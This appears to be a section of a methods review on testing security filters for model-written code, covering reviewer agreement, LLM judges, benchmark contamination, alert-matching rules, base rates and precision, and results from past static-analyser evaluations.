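People can label code that has no tests, including fragments that don't run. The main drawback is the time this takes, which researchers try to limit. Firouzi and Ghafari had one reviewer read all 1,080 of their programs and a second read a sample of 108, so the other 972 labels (90%) depend on one person's judgment.

The reviewers checked only whether the weakness that the task targeted was present. The study's two static analysers often reported other types of weakness, and nobody knows whether those alerts were correct.

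The 1,080 programs are also less varied than one might expect, because they are ten answers to each of 108 tasks. The tasks came from two older sets, including LLMSecEval. Wang and colleagues found only 51 distinct problems among LLMSecEval's 150 prompts.

Lunghi and colleagues asked a much broader question. Two software engineering experts, with eight and seven years of experience, each read the same 50 programs and labelled every one secure or not secure. A program counted as secure if it contained no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. From the totals in the paper, one can reconstruct how the labels fell:

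| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: not secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First expert: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The experts agreed on 33 of the 50 programs, or 66%. This sounds better than it is, because two people who labelled at random would also agree on many. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

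The first expert called 60% of the programs secure and the second called 34% secure. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "secure" for about 20% of the programs (0.60 × 0.34) and "not secure" for about 26% (0.40 × 0.66), so they would have agreed on about 46.8% by chance. They actually agreed on 66%, which gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.468) ÷ (1 − 0.468), or 0.36. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.36 is "fair" agreement.

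Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94 for their two reviewers. If both reviewers called about 61% of the programs secure, they disagreed on roughly three of the 108.

The difference in the question probably explains most of this gap. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the first expert in the broader study accepted a program that the second rejected, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. Whether a program is "secure" depends on who might attack it, what they could control and how much harm is enough to count. Experts have much less of this to judge when they are asked only whether one particular weakness is present.

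Reviewers also disagree when asked a broad question about whether code works. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues gave three reviewers, each with more than six years of Python experience, 30 programs and a written definition of "functional". One reviewer rejected 3 programs and another rejected 24. The average kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.09, barely better than chance.

The studies differ in other ways too. Firouzi and Ghafari had their reviewers discuss disagreements and sent the unresolved ones to a faculty expert, and it's unclear from the paper whether the 0.94 applies to the labels before or after this discussion. The programs also came from different tasks and different models. The comparison would be cleaner if the same people answered both questions about the same code.

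A tester can get experts to agree more often by narrowing the question, but then most of the possible flaws go unlabelled. The broad question is closer to what a user of a filter wants to know, but the experts' disagreement over it limits what a score can mean. If the second expert were a filter and the first expert's labels were the ground truth, the filter would flag 33 programs, 18 of them correctly, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 55%. With the roles reversed, recall would be 55% and precision 90%. A filter with either pair of scores might be no worse than an experienced engineer who used a different standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

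### Language models as judges

A language model can label thousands of programs for little money, without tests or running the code. Lunghi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge security on tasks from RiskyPy, a set of machine-generated Python tasks, and checked its judgments against the two experts' 50 labels.

| Comparison | Programs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 50 | 66% | 0.36 |
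| Judge and one expert | 50 | 74% | 0.46 |
| Judge and the other expert | 50 | 72% | 0.47 |
| Judge and both experts, where they agreed | 33 | 85% | 0.70 |

The judge agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other, but this doesn't show that it is more accurate than they are. On the 17 programs where the experts disagreed, its yes-or-no answer had to match one of them, and it matched one expert nine times and the other eight times. Its strictness seems to fall between theirs.

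The 33 programs on which the experts agreed are a better test because their correct labels are less in doubt. The judge labeled five of them differently from the experts, about one in seven, though with only 33 programs the real rate could be well above or below that. If those five labels were mistakes, and if such mistakes were as common in the rest of the data, they could easily hide a difference of a few percentage points between two filters.

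High agreement with a majority vote also needs careful interpretation. In the study of whether programs work, the judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with the majority of the three reviewers on 26 of 29 programs, for a kappa of 0.79. But the strictest and the most lenient reviewer must have disagreed on at least 20 programs. The third reviewer cast the deciding vote on those, so the judge may mostly have agreed with one person. In all three disagreements with the majority, the judge rejected code that the majority had accepted.

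An LLM judge is least convincing when the filter is also an LLM reviewer, because two similar models may miss the same flaw. This would have the same effect as in the first row of the exploit table.

### Public examples and freshly generated tasks

Even with a good oracle, a test is unreliable if the tool has already seen the answers. This problem, called contamination, affects much of the public material. The students who built SecEvalPlus also built a companion set, SecEvalBase, with 115 tasks from an older benchmark, SecurityEval. According to Wang and colleagues, SecurityEval's vulnerable examples came from the CWE site, CodeQL's documentation, an earlier study of Copilot, and the rules of SonarSource, a company that sells another static analyser. Some of the tasks in Firouzi and Ghafari's study also came from SecurityEval.

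Such examples can favour both kinds of filter. A language model has probably read the CWE pages during training, including the explanations of what is wrong and how to fix it. An example from CodeQL's documentation illustrates something that CodeQL detects, so finding it is weak evidence that CodeQL would catch flaws that nobody had in mind when writing the rule. The effect is weaker when a model writes a new program for the task, because the filter then scans that program instead of the published example. But the task still steers the model towards a kind of flaw that the analyser has a rule for.

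Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are public too, and so are their answers, so a vendor can adjust its rules to score well on them. Juliet's function names also include the words "good" and "bad", and its comments point out the flaws. A tester has to remove those words and comments before an LLM reviewer reads the code.

Fresh tasks avoid most of this, and those in RiskyPy, by Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, cost only about five US cents each. Their pipeline starts from 12 risky areas of programming, such as running shell commands and reading files that a user names. It takes every combination of one, two or three areas, 298 in all, and has a DeepSeek model write a realistic task for each without mentioning security. A small model must then write a solution that an LLM judge accepts as working. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, writes another solution, and the pipeline keeps the task only if Bandit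 or Semgrep raises an alert on it. Failed tasks get several rewrites. The published set contains 101 tasks, and Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73.

The last step makes RiskyPy poorly suited to measuring the recall of Bandit or Semgrep, because every task in it has already led a model to write code that at least one of them flags. Missing permission checks (CWE-862) never appear among the findings, probably because general rules can't detect them in a single file. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues warn of this bias themselves.

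They also give evidence of its likely size. They had two other models write programs for the 101 published tasks and for 176 tasks that the pipeline had dropped because the small model couldn't solve them. For the published tasks, Bandit raised no alert on 10% of one model's programs and 5% of the other's, compared with 30% and 27% for the dropped tasks. The two groups of tasks also differ in difficulty, but broken programs don't explain the gap.

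Lunghi and colleagues took their labels from an LLM judge, but using a judge doesn't change which tasks are in the test set. In their results, the same two analysers flagged at least 80% of the programs that worked but were vulnerable on RiskyPy, and at most 6% of those on SecEvalPlus.

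## Turning alerts into a score

Even with reliable labels, a tester needs a matching rule to decide which alerts count as catches. Suppose a program has an SQL injection flaw on line 40, and a filter's only alert is about an outdated hash function on line 12. The filter has flagged a vulnerable program but missed the SQL injection flaw, so whether the alert counts as a catch depends on the matching rule.

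### Matching rules

A matching rule can require an alert to be in the right file, function or line, and it can also require the alert to name the right type of weakness. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran six analysers on programs with 192 known vulnerabilities and scored the same alerts under four rules. The best tool, a commercial product that they don't name, had these recall figures:

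| | Any alert counts | Alert must name the right class of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one affected function | 53% | 30% |
| In every affected function | 36% | 20% |

The tool's alerts are the same in all four cells, but its recall under the most generous rule is more than two and a half times its recall under the strictest.

Matching by type requires a common vocabulary, because analysers name flaws differently and at different levels of detail. One tool may report "double free" (CWE-415) when the label is "use after free" (CWE-416), a closely related memory error. To avoid counting this as a miss, Lipp and colleagues grouped the CWEs into five broad classes. But 117 of their 192 vulnerabilities fall into one class, CWE-664, so a tool that put every alert in that class would match the correct class for 61% of the vulnerabilities.

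The choice of rule can also change which tool scores highest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven free tools on 165 Java programs, each with one CVE. They applied four rules automatically, then checked by hand whether the alerts that passed the strictest rule named the specific CWE. The table shows how many CVEs three of the tools detected. Horusec is an open-source scanner that searches code using regular expressions, and a method is Java's version of a function.

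| Matching rule | Semgrep | Horusec | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file, any type | 60 | 57 | 24 |
| Right file, right class | 31 | 38 | 15 |
| Right method, any type | 37 | 46 | 20 |
| Right method, right class | 17 | 28 | 13 |
| Right method, specific CWE checked by hand | 9 | 21 | 11 |

Semgrep leads under the loosest rule and comes last of the three under the strictest.

Scoring rules based only on an alert's location reward tools that raise many alerts. A tool that flagged a fifth of all functions at random would "detect" about a fifth of the vulnerabilities that affect a single function. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools* (2024) found that one analyser could raise an alert in a vulnerable function for 52% of the code changes that introduced vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of the alerts in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

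Requiring the exact line can instead count useful alerts as misses. In an example from Lipp and colleagues, a size calculation on line 3 of a C function can overflow, and the damage occurs from line 6 onwards. None of the six analysers flagged line 3, but three flagged later lines where the flaw could take effect. A rule that accepted only line 3 would count all three as misses. Lipp and colleagues therefore matched alerts by function. They had checked seven programs and found that the mistake and its effects were in the same function for an average of 92% of the vulnerabilities.

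Human judgement can replace a fixed rule. In NIST's sixth exposition, analysts followed the path that leads to each bug and rated the tools' warnings as a miss, a hint, or a partial, alternate or exact match. Only the three kinds of match counted as detections. Delaitre and colleagues report that this still left some cases undecided. Four of the bugs injected into SQLite took effect in the same function, and some tools flagged the function without showing how the data got there, so the analysts couldn't tell which bug a tool had found.

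The right scoring rule for an output filter depends on what the filter does with an alert. If it blocks the whole program, any alert will keep a vulnerable program from the user, even one unrelated to the vulnerability. Lunghi and colleagues scored alerts this way, counting a program as flagged if it set off at least one. If the filter sends the code back for revision, the type of alert matters more, because the model will revise the code to address whatever the alert describes.

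A tester also needs a rule for scans that fail. When CodeQL produced no results for one group of programs after running for more than two weeks, Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 of that group's vulnerabilities as missed, which capped CodeQL's recall at 69%. That is fair to a buyer who needs a tool that finishes, but the score doesn't separate vulnerabilities the tool overlooked from those in programs it never finished scanning.

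### Alerts that remain after the fix

An alert that satisfies the matching rule may still have nothing to do with the flaw, so Li and colleagues also scanned the repaired version of each program to see whether the alert disappeared. The table covers the CVEs that each tool had detected under their strictest rule:

| Tool | CVEs detected | Same alert after the fix | Alert gone after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
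| Horusec | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| CodeQL | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 9 | 4 | 5 |

SpotBugs with its security plugin ranks second of the seven tools if every detection counts, but fifth if only those in the last column count. Li and colleagues explain that the repairs often changed very little code, and the tools' rules were too coarse to detect the difference.

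An alert that remains after the fix can still be useful if it led a reviewer to the right method or points to a second flaw. But it is a serious problem for a filter that keeps sending code back to the model until the alerts stop, because the model could repair the flaw correctly and its code would still fail the next scan.

Such alerts don't count toward NIST's discrimination rate, which is the share of flaws for which a tool earns one of CAS's "discriminations". The rate can still be too high if the two versions look very different. For Sakai, an online learning system, NIST's team created SQL injection flaws by replacing a safe kind of database call with an unsafe one. A tool could tell the versions apart by the name of the call, without working out whether the program had filtered the user's input. Tools that found any of these flaws had discrimination rates of 40% to 67%, and Delaitre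 and colleagues suspect that this difference inflated the rates.

### The base rate and lift

The invented filter flags 50% of vulnerable programs and 10% of safe ones. When 400 of 1,000 programs were vulnerable, its precision was 77%. Suppose the company switches to a safer model and only 40 of the next 1,000 programs are vulnerable. The same filter now flags 20 of those 40 and 96 of the 960 safe ones, so its precision falls to 20 out of 116, or 17%.

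In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

| Base rate | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 60 | 77% | 1.9 |
| 4% | 20 | 96 | 17% | 4.3 |

The base rate can be much lower still in ordinary software. In Lipp and colleagues' programs, 223 of 55,203 functions (0.4%) had a known vulnerability. A filter with the same recall and false-alarm rate per function would have a precision of about 2% on those programs. Precision on an artificial suite such as Juliet is a poor guide to precision on real projects. Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024) report in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* that analysers have high precision, contrary to their reputation, but they measured it on synthetic Java code.

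Lift, in the last column of the table, is precision divided by the base rate. It measures how much more likely a flagged program is to be vulnerable than one picked at random. A lift of 1 means an alert carries no information.

A filter can have high precision and no lift. Lunghi and colleagues measured a precision of 80% on the working programs that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for SecEvalPlus, but 81% of those programs were insecure, so the lift was 0.99. The analysers flagged only about 15 of the programs, too few for a firm conclusion. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, Semgrep's precision was only 52%, but the base rate was 39%, so the lift was 1.3 and the alerts were somewhat informative.

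Lifts from tests with very different base rates aren't comparable. Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, so its maximum is 2.5 at a base rate of 40% and 25 at 4%. The invented filter's lift more than doubles between the two rows, although the filter stays the same.

### The OWASP Benchmark score

The OWASP Benchmark uses a score that doesn't depend on the base rate:

score = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

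These are recall and the false-alarm rate under other names. In an example on OWASP's *Benchmark* page, a tool that flags 98% of the vulnerable cases and 5% of the safe ones scores 93. A tool scores 0 if it flags everything or nothing, and about 0 if it flags cases at random.

This makes the score useful for identifying tools that flag almost everything. Among the working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote on RiskyPy, the analysers in Lunghi and colleagues' study flagged 94% of the insecure ones. But they also flagged about 86% of the secure ones, as calculated from the published totals, so the score would be only 8.

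The score doesn't show how many false alarms a user will see for each real flaw. The invented filter scores 40 at both base rates, although its precision is 77% at one and 17% at the other. The score also gives equal weight to the percentage of vulnerable programs missed and the percentage of safe programs flagged. A filter that caught 90% of vulnerable programs and flagged 50% of safe ones would score 40 too. In 1,000 programs at a base rate of 4%, it would catch 36 vulnerable programs instead of 20 but raise 480 false alarms instead of 96. A bank and a hobbyist might reasonably choose different filters.

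The score also depends on which cases count as safe. Many of the Benchmark's cases build a database command in an unsafe way but put only fixed text into it. OWASP classes these as safe because nobody can exploit them, so a tool that warns about the bad practice loses points unless it marks such warnings separately. In 2015, OWASP removed a group of cross-site scripting cases after several vendors disputed its labels.

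In *Takeaways from building a SAST product*, SonarSource describes discarding 372 of the 1,572 injection cases because it disagreed with them, and reports a score of 84 for its own analyser on the remaining 1,200. Some of its objections may be right, such as its argument that creating a file object from user input is harmless until the program reads or writes the file. But a score on cases the vendor selected can't be compared with another tool's score on the full set.

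### Checking the code that a filter passed

Reading only the flagged programs measures precision but not recall. For the original 1,000 programs, a reviewer who read only the 260 flagged ones would find 200 vulnerable. Recall could then be anywhere from 21%, if the other 740 were all vulnerable, to 100%, if they were all safe.

Many studies stop after reviewing the alerts. Starting with its second exposition, NIST drew 30 warnings at random from each tool's report, favouring the severe ones, and checked whether they were correct. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared detection techniques on one Java application, and two researchers reviewed the static analysers' alerts to remove false positives. Comparing techniques can reveal some of the flaws that the analysers missed, but not those that every technique missed. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a study of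 model-written code in which people reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones. Reviewing only the warnings can't reveal vulnerabilities that the tools missed.

The most complete solution is to label everything. Firouzi and Ghafari did this, as did Lunghi and colleagues. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) examines Python code that passes static analysis but fails when tests run it.

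When labelling every program is impractical, reviewers can estimate recall from a random sample of the unflagged code. If a reviewer read 100 of the 740 unflagged programs and found 27 vulnerable, the best estimate would be 200 missed vulnerabilities and a recall of 50%. Allowing for sampling error, recall could plausibly be between about 43% and 60%.

Sampling works much less well when vulnerabilities are rare. At a base rate of 4%, the invented filter passes 884 programs, of which 20 are vulnerable. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of the vulnerable programs on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none. A tester who drew a sample with none would estimate the recall at 100%, twice the true figure.

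### Uncertainty in small tests

If a filter catches 24 of 30 vulnerable programs, its measured recall is 80%. A different 30 programs would probably have given a different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.14

The interval is therefore about 80% plus or minus 14 points, or 66% to 94%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives about 63% to 90%. Tests of this size are common. For example, NIST's SQLite and Sakai test cases had 30 injected bugs each.

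Halving the uncertainty in recall takes four times as many vulnerable programs. Safe programs don't help, because recall doesn't depend on them. At a base rate of 4%, a tester would have to label about 750 programs to get 30 vulnerable ones, and 3,000 to get 120.

The formula also assumes that each program is independent of the others. Firouzi and Ghafari had ten answers to each task, and a filter that misses a flaw in one answer may well miss it in the other nine. They report a recall of 54% for Semgrep. If the roughly 421 vulnerable programs were all independent, the interval would be plus or minus 5 points. If the ten answers to a task always gave the same result, there would in effect be only about 42 vulnerable programs, and the interval would be plus or minus 15 points. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two.

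### Comparing results on the same tasks

Two filters are easier to compare if both scan the same programs, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Suppose that filter A catches 70 of 100 vulnerable programs and filter B catches 60. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they disagree:

| | Filters mostly agree | Filters often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 58 | 40 |
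| Only A catches it | 12 | 30 |
| Only B catches it | 2 | 20 |
| Neither catches it | 28 | 10 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.01 | 0.20 |

McNemar's test uses only the programs on which the filters disagree. If the filters were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A. With 14 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1% of the time. With 50, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20% of the time. A is 10 points ahead in both columns, but only the left-hand column gives good evidence that A is better.

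Lunghi and colleagues used this test to compare guided with unguided generation on the same tasks. Because they compared many methods, they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Without a correction, 20 comparisons between equally good methods would produce one "significant" result on average. On RiskyPy's 73 tasks, one repair method raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs by 9.1 points, which wasn't significant, while another method produced a significant gain of 11.0 points.

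### Repeated runs and frozen versions

Even if a filter always gives the same verdict on the same code, the model that writes the code may produce a different program each time. Lunghi and colleagues ran the two models they accessed over the internet three times each and averaged the results. They ran the third model, on their own server, only once because it gave identical outputs when repeated. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance variation in the model's answers but don't broaden the test, which still covers only 73 tasks.

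A tool may also be updated between tests, which can change its findings. In *New Version, New Answer*, Reinhold, Weber and colleagues (2023) scanned 660 compiled programs with several versions of two security tools and found that the results changed substantially between versions. Those tools scan compiled programs, not source code, so the effect may be larger or smaller for output filters.

Recording the version number of the main program isn't enough, because other parts of the tool also change over time. For CodeQL, Tang and colleagues list the query sets, the descriptions of libraries, and the component that turns source code into a database. To avoid such changes, Lunghi and colleagues saved a fixed copy of 225 Semgrep rules and used it throughout their experiments.

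Freezing a tool's version makes a test repeatable, but the results may go out of date. Lipp and colleagues had to use a 2018 version of Infer, Meta's static analyser, because it was the only one they could run on the old system that some of their test programs needed. OWASP asks anyone who publishes a Benchmark score to give the tool's version, its configuration, any changes to the default rules and the steps to reproduce the result.

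## What earlier tests of static analysers found

Many output filters are ordinary static analysers, so earlier tests of these tools on human-written code are useful evidence. Four large evaluations included known vulnerabilities in real programs. The first, *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, 2015), tested three commercial tools. In three of the four evaluations, the best single tool found fewer than 20% of the real vulnerabilities. In the other, the best tool found 20% to 53%, depending on how warnings were matched to vulnerabilities.

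| Evaluation | Tools | Known vulnerabilities in real programs | Found by the best single tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi (2015) | 3 | 44, in C and Java | 18% |
| Lipp and colleagues (2022) | 6 | 192, in C and C++ | 20% to 53% |
| Delaitre and colleagues (2023) | 11 | 49, in one C program | 18% |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | 7 | 165, in Java | 13% |

### Three commercial tools on synthetic and real code

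For the synthetic part of their test, Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi used Juliet and kept only the weakness types that all three tools were supposed to detect. This left 21,265 flawed C and C++ programs of 22 types, and 7,516 flawed Java programs of 19 types. They counted an alert as a catch if it was in the flawed function and had the right CWE, or one directly above or below it in the CWE hierarchy.

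All three tools missed every example of 6 of the 22 C/C++ weakness types (27%) and 2 of the 19 Java types (11%). The paper's abstract describes these percentages as shares of vulnerabilities. The missed types were mostly small, and together they account for 4.5% of the C/C++ programs and 0.5% of the Java programs. The share of programs that all three tools missed could be far higher, because a tool got credit for a type if it caught just one example.

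Recall over all the programs is more informative:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet C/C++: recall | 25% | 32% | 59% |
| Juliet C/C++: false-alarm rate | 35% | 12% | 7% |
| Juliet Java: recall | 14% | 26% | 3% |
| Juliet Java: false-alarm rate | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Real C programs: found, out of 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Real Java program: found, out of 32 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Tool C did better than random guessing on C/C++, although the paper compares the tools' ability to detect vulnerabilities with random guessing because most of the recall figures were near or below 50%. Tool C flagged 59% of the flawed C/C++ functions and only 7% of the safe ones, whereas a coin toss would flag half of each. Tool A looks worse than a coin toss on C/C++, but the scoring counted any security alert in a safe function as a mistake, while an alert in a flawed function counted as a catch only if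 it named the right type of vulnerability.

The real vulnerabilities came from old versions of the compression program Gzip, the mail server Dovecot and the Java web server Tomcat. Across the three programs, each tool raised about 13,000 to 22,000 warnings and found 3 to 8 of the 44 vulnerabilities. Tool A's warnings for three of the eight vulnerabilities it found, and Tool C's for two of its six, still appeared after the code was fixed. Many of Tomcat's vulnerabilities were spread over several files, which makes them hard for any tool that looks at one file at a time to detect.

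### 192 vulnerabilities in C and C++

Lipp and colleagues ran five free analysers and one commercial product on 27 open-source programs with 1.15 million lines of code. The commercial product missed the fewest vulnerabilities under all four of their matching rules, but it still missed between 47% and 80%, depending on the rule. The best free analyser trailed it by 24 percentage points under the loosest rule and by 6 points under the strictest.

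More sophisticated analysis didn't always help. Flawfinder searches the text of the code for calls to C functions that have often caused vulnerabilities. When an alert in one affected function counted as finding the vulnerability, Flawfinder found about as many as CodeQL while flagging a smaller share of all functions. Part of the reason is that CodeQL never finished scanning some of the programs.

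### NIST's expositions

NIST began its Static Analysis Tool Expositions in 2008 to learn how to evaluate tools. In a message to a security mailing list, *Re: The Static Analysis Market and You*, Christey (2008) described the first one as an exposition, not a scientific experiment. Christey had helped evaluate the results as part of a job at MITRE and considered the human analysis neither reliable nor repeatable.

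The sixth exposition, which Delaitre and colleagues reported in 2023, had a more careful procedure. It is also a better test of tools in expert hands, because the makers ran most of them themselves, in 2018 and 2019. Eleven tools scanned a version of Wireshark with 49 existing bugs and 26 that NIST had injected. Three tools found none of the 75. The other eight had these recall figures:

| Tool | C | B | K | D | E | H | F | G |
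|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bugs | 18% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Injected bugs | 31% | 19% | 12% | 31% | 35% | 35% | 42% | 31% |

On average, the tools found about 9% of the existing bugs and 29% of the injected ones. Tool F would have come first in a test that used only injected bugs, but it found just one of the 49 existing ones. NIST later judged nine of the injected bugs nearly impossible for a static analyser to distinguish from valid code. Leaving those out would raise the average for injected bugs to about 45%.

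Recall fell steeply as the bugs became more complex. Tool C, the best overall on Wireshark, found 56% of the bugs that NIST rated low in complexity, which typically sit inside a single function. It found 18% of the medium ones, 14% of the high ones and none of the 12 that NIST rated extreme.

Results also varied widely between programs. On cross-site scripting flaws in DSpace, the tools that found anything had discrimination rates from 0% to 87%. NIST warns readers not to use the results to choose a tool or to judge how useful static analysis is in general, partly because the results may not apply to other software.

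### What Java tools claim to cover and what they find

Li and colleagues ran their seven free Java tools on the OWASP Benchmark as well as on the 165 real programs. On the Benchmark they calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the real programs, the figures below use their strictest matching rule.

They also compared each tool's documented coverage with its results. Using the tools' documentation, they mapped about 1,800 rules to CWE types. They excluded the CVEs they judged hard for any static analyser to detect, then counted how many of the rest each tool was documented as supporting.

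| Tool | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | Real CVEs the tool claims to support | Real CVEs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84% | 113 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 83% | 128 | 17 |
| Semgrep | 80% | 79 | 9 |
| CodeQL | 49% | 140 | 11 |
| Horusec | 30% | 107 | 21 |
| SonarQube | 27% | 98 | 9 |
| Insider | 14% | 95 | 4 |

The seven tools' claims add up to 760 CVEs, but their detections add up to only 72. Li and colleagues therefore say the tools overstate their abilities by 90.5%. That is harsh, because a rule for a type of weakness isn't a promise to catch every example. But a buyer who compares filters by their lists of supported CWEs will learn very little about recall. CodeQL claims to support the most CVEs, but Horusec detected almost twice as many as CodeQL did, with far fewer rules.

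Horusec detected 21 of the 165 CVEs (12.7%). The seven tools together detected 48 and missed the other 117 (70.9%). Only three of the missed CVEs had no rule in any of the tools. Li and colleagues attribute at least 90 of the misses to rules that were too weak to recognise the flaw in real code.

One library strongly affects these figures. Of the 165 CVEs, 38 come from jackson-databind, which converts data into Java objects, and no tool detected any of them. Excluding them would lower the share that every tool missed from 71% to 62% and raise Horusec's recall from 13% to 17%.

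### Why synthetic scores run higher

Synthetic flaws are usually easier to trace than real ones. In one OWASP Benchmark case, text from a browser cookie becomes part of a file name a few lines later in the same method. An attacker could use it to reach files outside the intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal (CWE-22). In a real example, CVE-2018-9159, one method cleans a path inadequately and stores it in an object, and another method later uses the stored path to locate a file. To find this flaw, an analyser has to connect the two methods and detect that the cleaning is inadequate. Li and colleagues report that SpotBugs and CodeQL could detect all of the Benchmark's path-traversal cases but only 16.7% of the related CVEs.

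The selection of flaws also favours the tools. Juliet's makers deliberately included weakness types that existing tools could catch, according to Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, whose own test kept only the types that all three tools claimed to cover.

Some of the gap in the Java results comes from how the tools were scored. About 52% of the OWASP Benchmark's cases are vulnerable, so a tool that flagged every case would have an F1 score of 68%. Four of the seven tools scored lower than that. The results on real CVEs are recall figures, which aren't directly comparable with F1 scores.

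Synthetic tests can also rank tools in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem for buyers. Contrast scored highest on the OWASP Benchmark but found one real CVE, while Horusec came fifth on the Benchmark and found the most real CVEs. Lipp and colleagues describe a similar reversal in C and C++. Cppcheck did better than Flawfinder in an earlier study on Juliet, but Flawfinder did better on the real programs that Lipp and colleagues tested. Another study they cite gave Infer an average recall of 79% on four types of Juliet flaw, yet Infer was among the three weakest of the six tools in their own test.

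Tools sometimes score lower on synthetic code than on real code. In the 2015 test, Tools A and C had lower recall on Juliet's Java programs than on Tomcat. Integer overflows and unchecked array positions made up 64% of those Juliet programs, and only one of the three tools could detect each type. Counting every type equally raises Tool C's recall on the Java programs from 3% to 36%. The sixth NIST exposition also included more than 370 flaws in programs written for a US government contest in automated cyber defence, and no tool found more than 13% of them. Those programs used their own versions of standard memory and text functions, and Delaitre and colleagues suggest that the toolmakers may not have had time to configure their tools for them.

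### What combining tools gains and costs

Running several tools should raise recall if they miss different flaws. The best combinations in the test by Lipp and colleagues used five tools and missed between 30% and 69% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 47% to 80% for the commercial product alone. The gain was between 11 and 17 percentage points, depending on the matching rule. This amounted to 21 to 34 additional vulnerabilities, which the paper's summary mistakenly gives as percentage points. The best combinations of free tools found at least as many vulnerabilities as the commercial product.

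The five-tool combinations flagged an extra 15% of all functions, or about 8,300. Under the loosest rule, they found 34 more vulnerabilities, one for roughly every 240 extra functions. Flagging as many extra functions at random would probably have found between 15 and 20, so the combinations found only about twice as many as chance would. Some of the other flagged functions may contain unrecorded vulnerabilities, in which case the true number of extra functions per vulnerability is lower.

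The Java results are less encouraging. Four tools together detected 45 of the 165 CVEs, up from 21 for Horusec alone. But on 30 of the 45, at least one tool still reported the same CVE after the fix, so the combination failed to distinguish the two versions even if another tool did. That leaves 15 CVEs that the combination reported only before the fix, the same number as for Horusec alone.

The benefit also depends on which tools a company combines. In Wireshark, Tools E and H each found 12 bugs, but 10 of these were the same, so together they found only 14. Tools C and H together found 21. Delaitre and colleagues point out that overlap can be useful, because a bug that two independent tools report is more likely to be real. A filter that required two tools to agree would raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss every bug that only one of them found.

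### Would a tuned commercial product do better?

A vendor could reasonably object that the Java study's results come from free tools with default rules. The study excluded 54 commercial tools because of their cost and because their makers don't disclose how the rules work. The objection applies less well to the other three studies. Lipp and colleagues switched on every relevant security check a tool supported, even those off by default. Their commercial product beat the free tools but still missed almost half of the vulnerabilities under the most generous rule. All three tools in the 2015 test were commercial. In NIST's exposition, where the makers mostly ran the tools themselves, none found more than 18% of the existing Wireshark bugs.

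None of these evaluations tested a tool that a company had spent months adapting to its own code. Delaitre and colleagues note that in normal use, people write their own rules, suppress false alarms and even change how they write code to suit the tool. All the versions tested are also several years old. The newest in the Java study date from 2022, so the figures may not apply to what the same companies sell now.

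Vendors publish much better results for their own products. DeepSource, which sells a code scanner, reports that its tool caught 60 of 82 vulnerable cases (73% recall) in a set based on real CVEs and raised no false alarms on 83 fixed ones. The best single tool in the four evaluations caught 53% of real vulnerabilities. But DeepSource ran the comparison itself, and it could have studied the public CVEs and their fixes while writing its rules.

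Even if the counts are right, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5% despite there being no false alarms in 83 cases. At that rate, more than half of the alerts would be wrong in code with a 4% base rate of vulnerabilities.

### LLM reviewers on known vulnerabilities

Checkmarx's *Proof, Not Promises* reports that products based on general-purpose models missed most flaws, even though LLM reviewers don't depend on a fixed list of rules and so might catch flaws that older tools miss. The products had an F1 score of about 0.15, with very high precision and very low recall. For any precision above 50%, that score implies a recall of only 8% or 9%. Checkmarx sells a static analyser, and the article gives too little detail about the test set and model versions for anyone to check the result.

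Results were more favourable in the test by Neef and colleagues on four WordPress plugins, where even Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability every time in 35% of the plugin-prompt combinations. But four plugins are far too few to establish a general detection rate, and the models had much less code to search than a scanner would in a large project.

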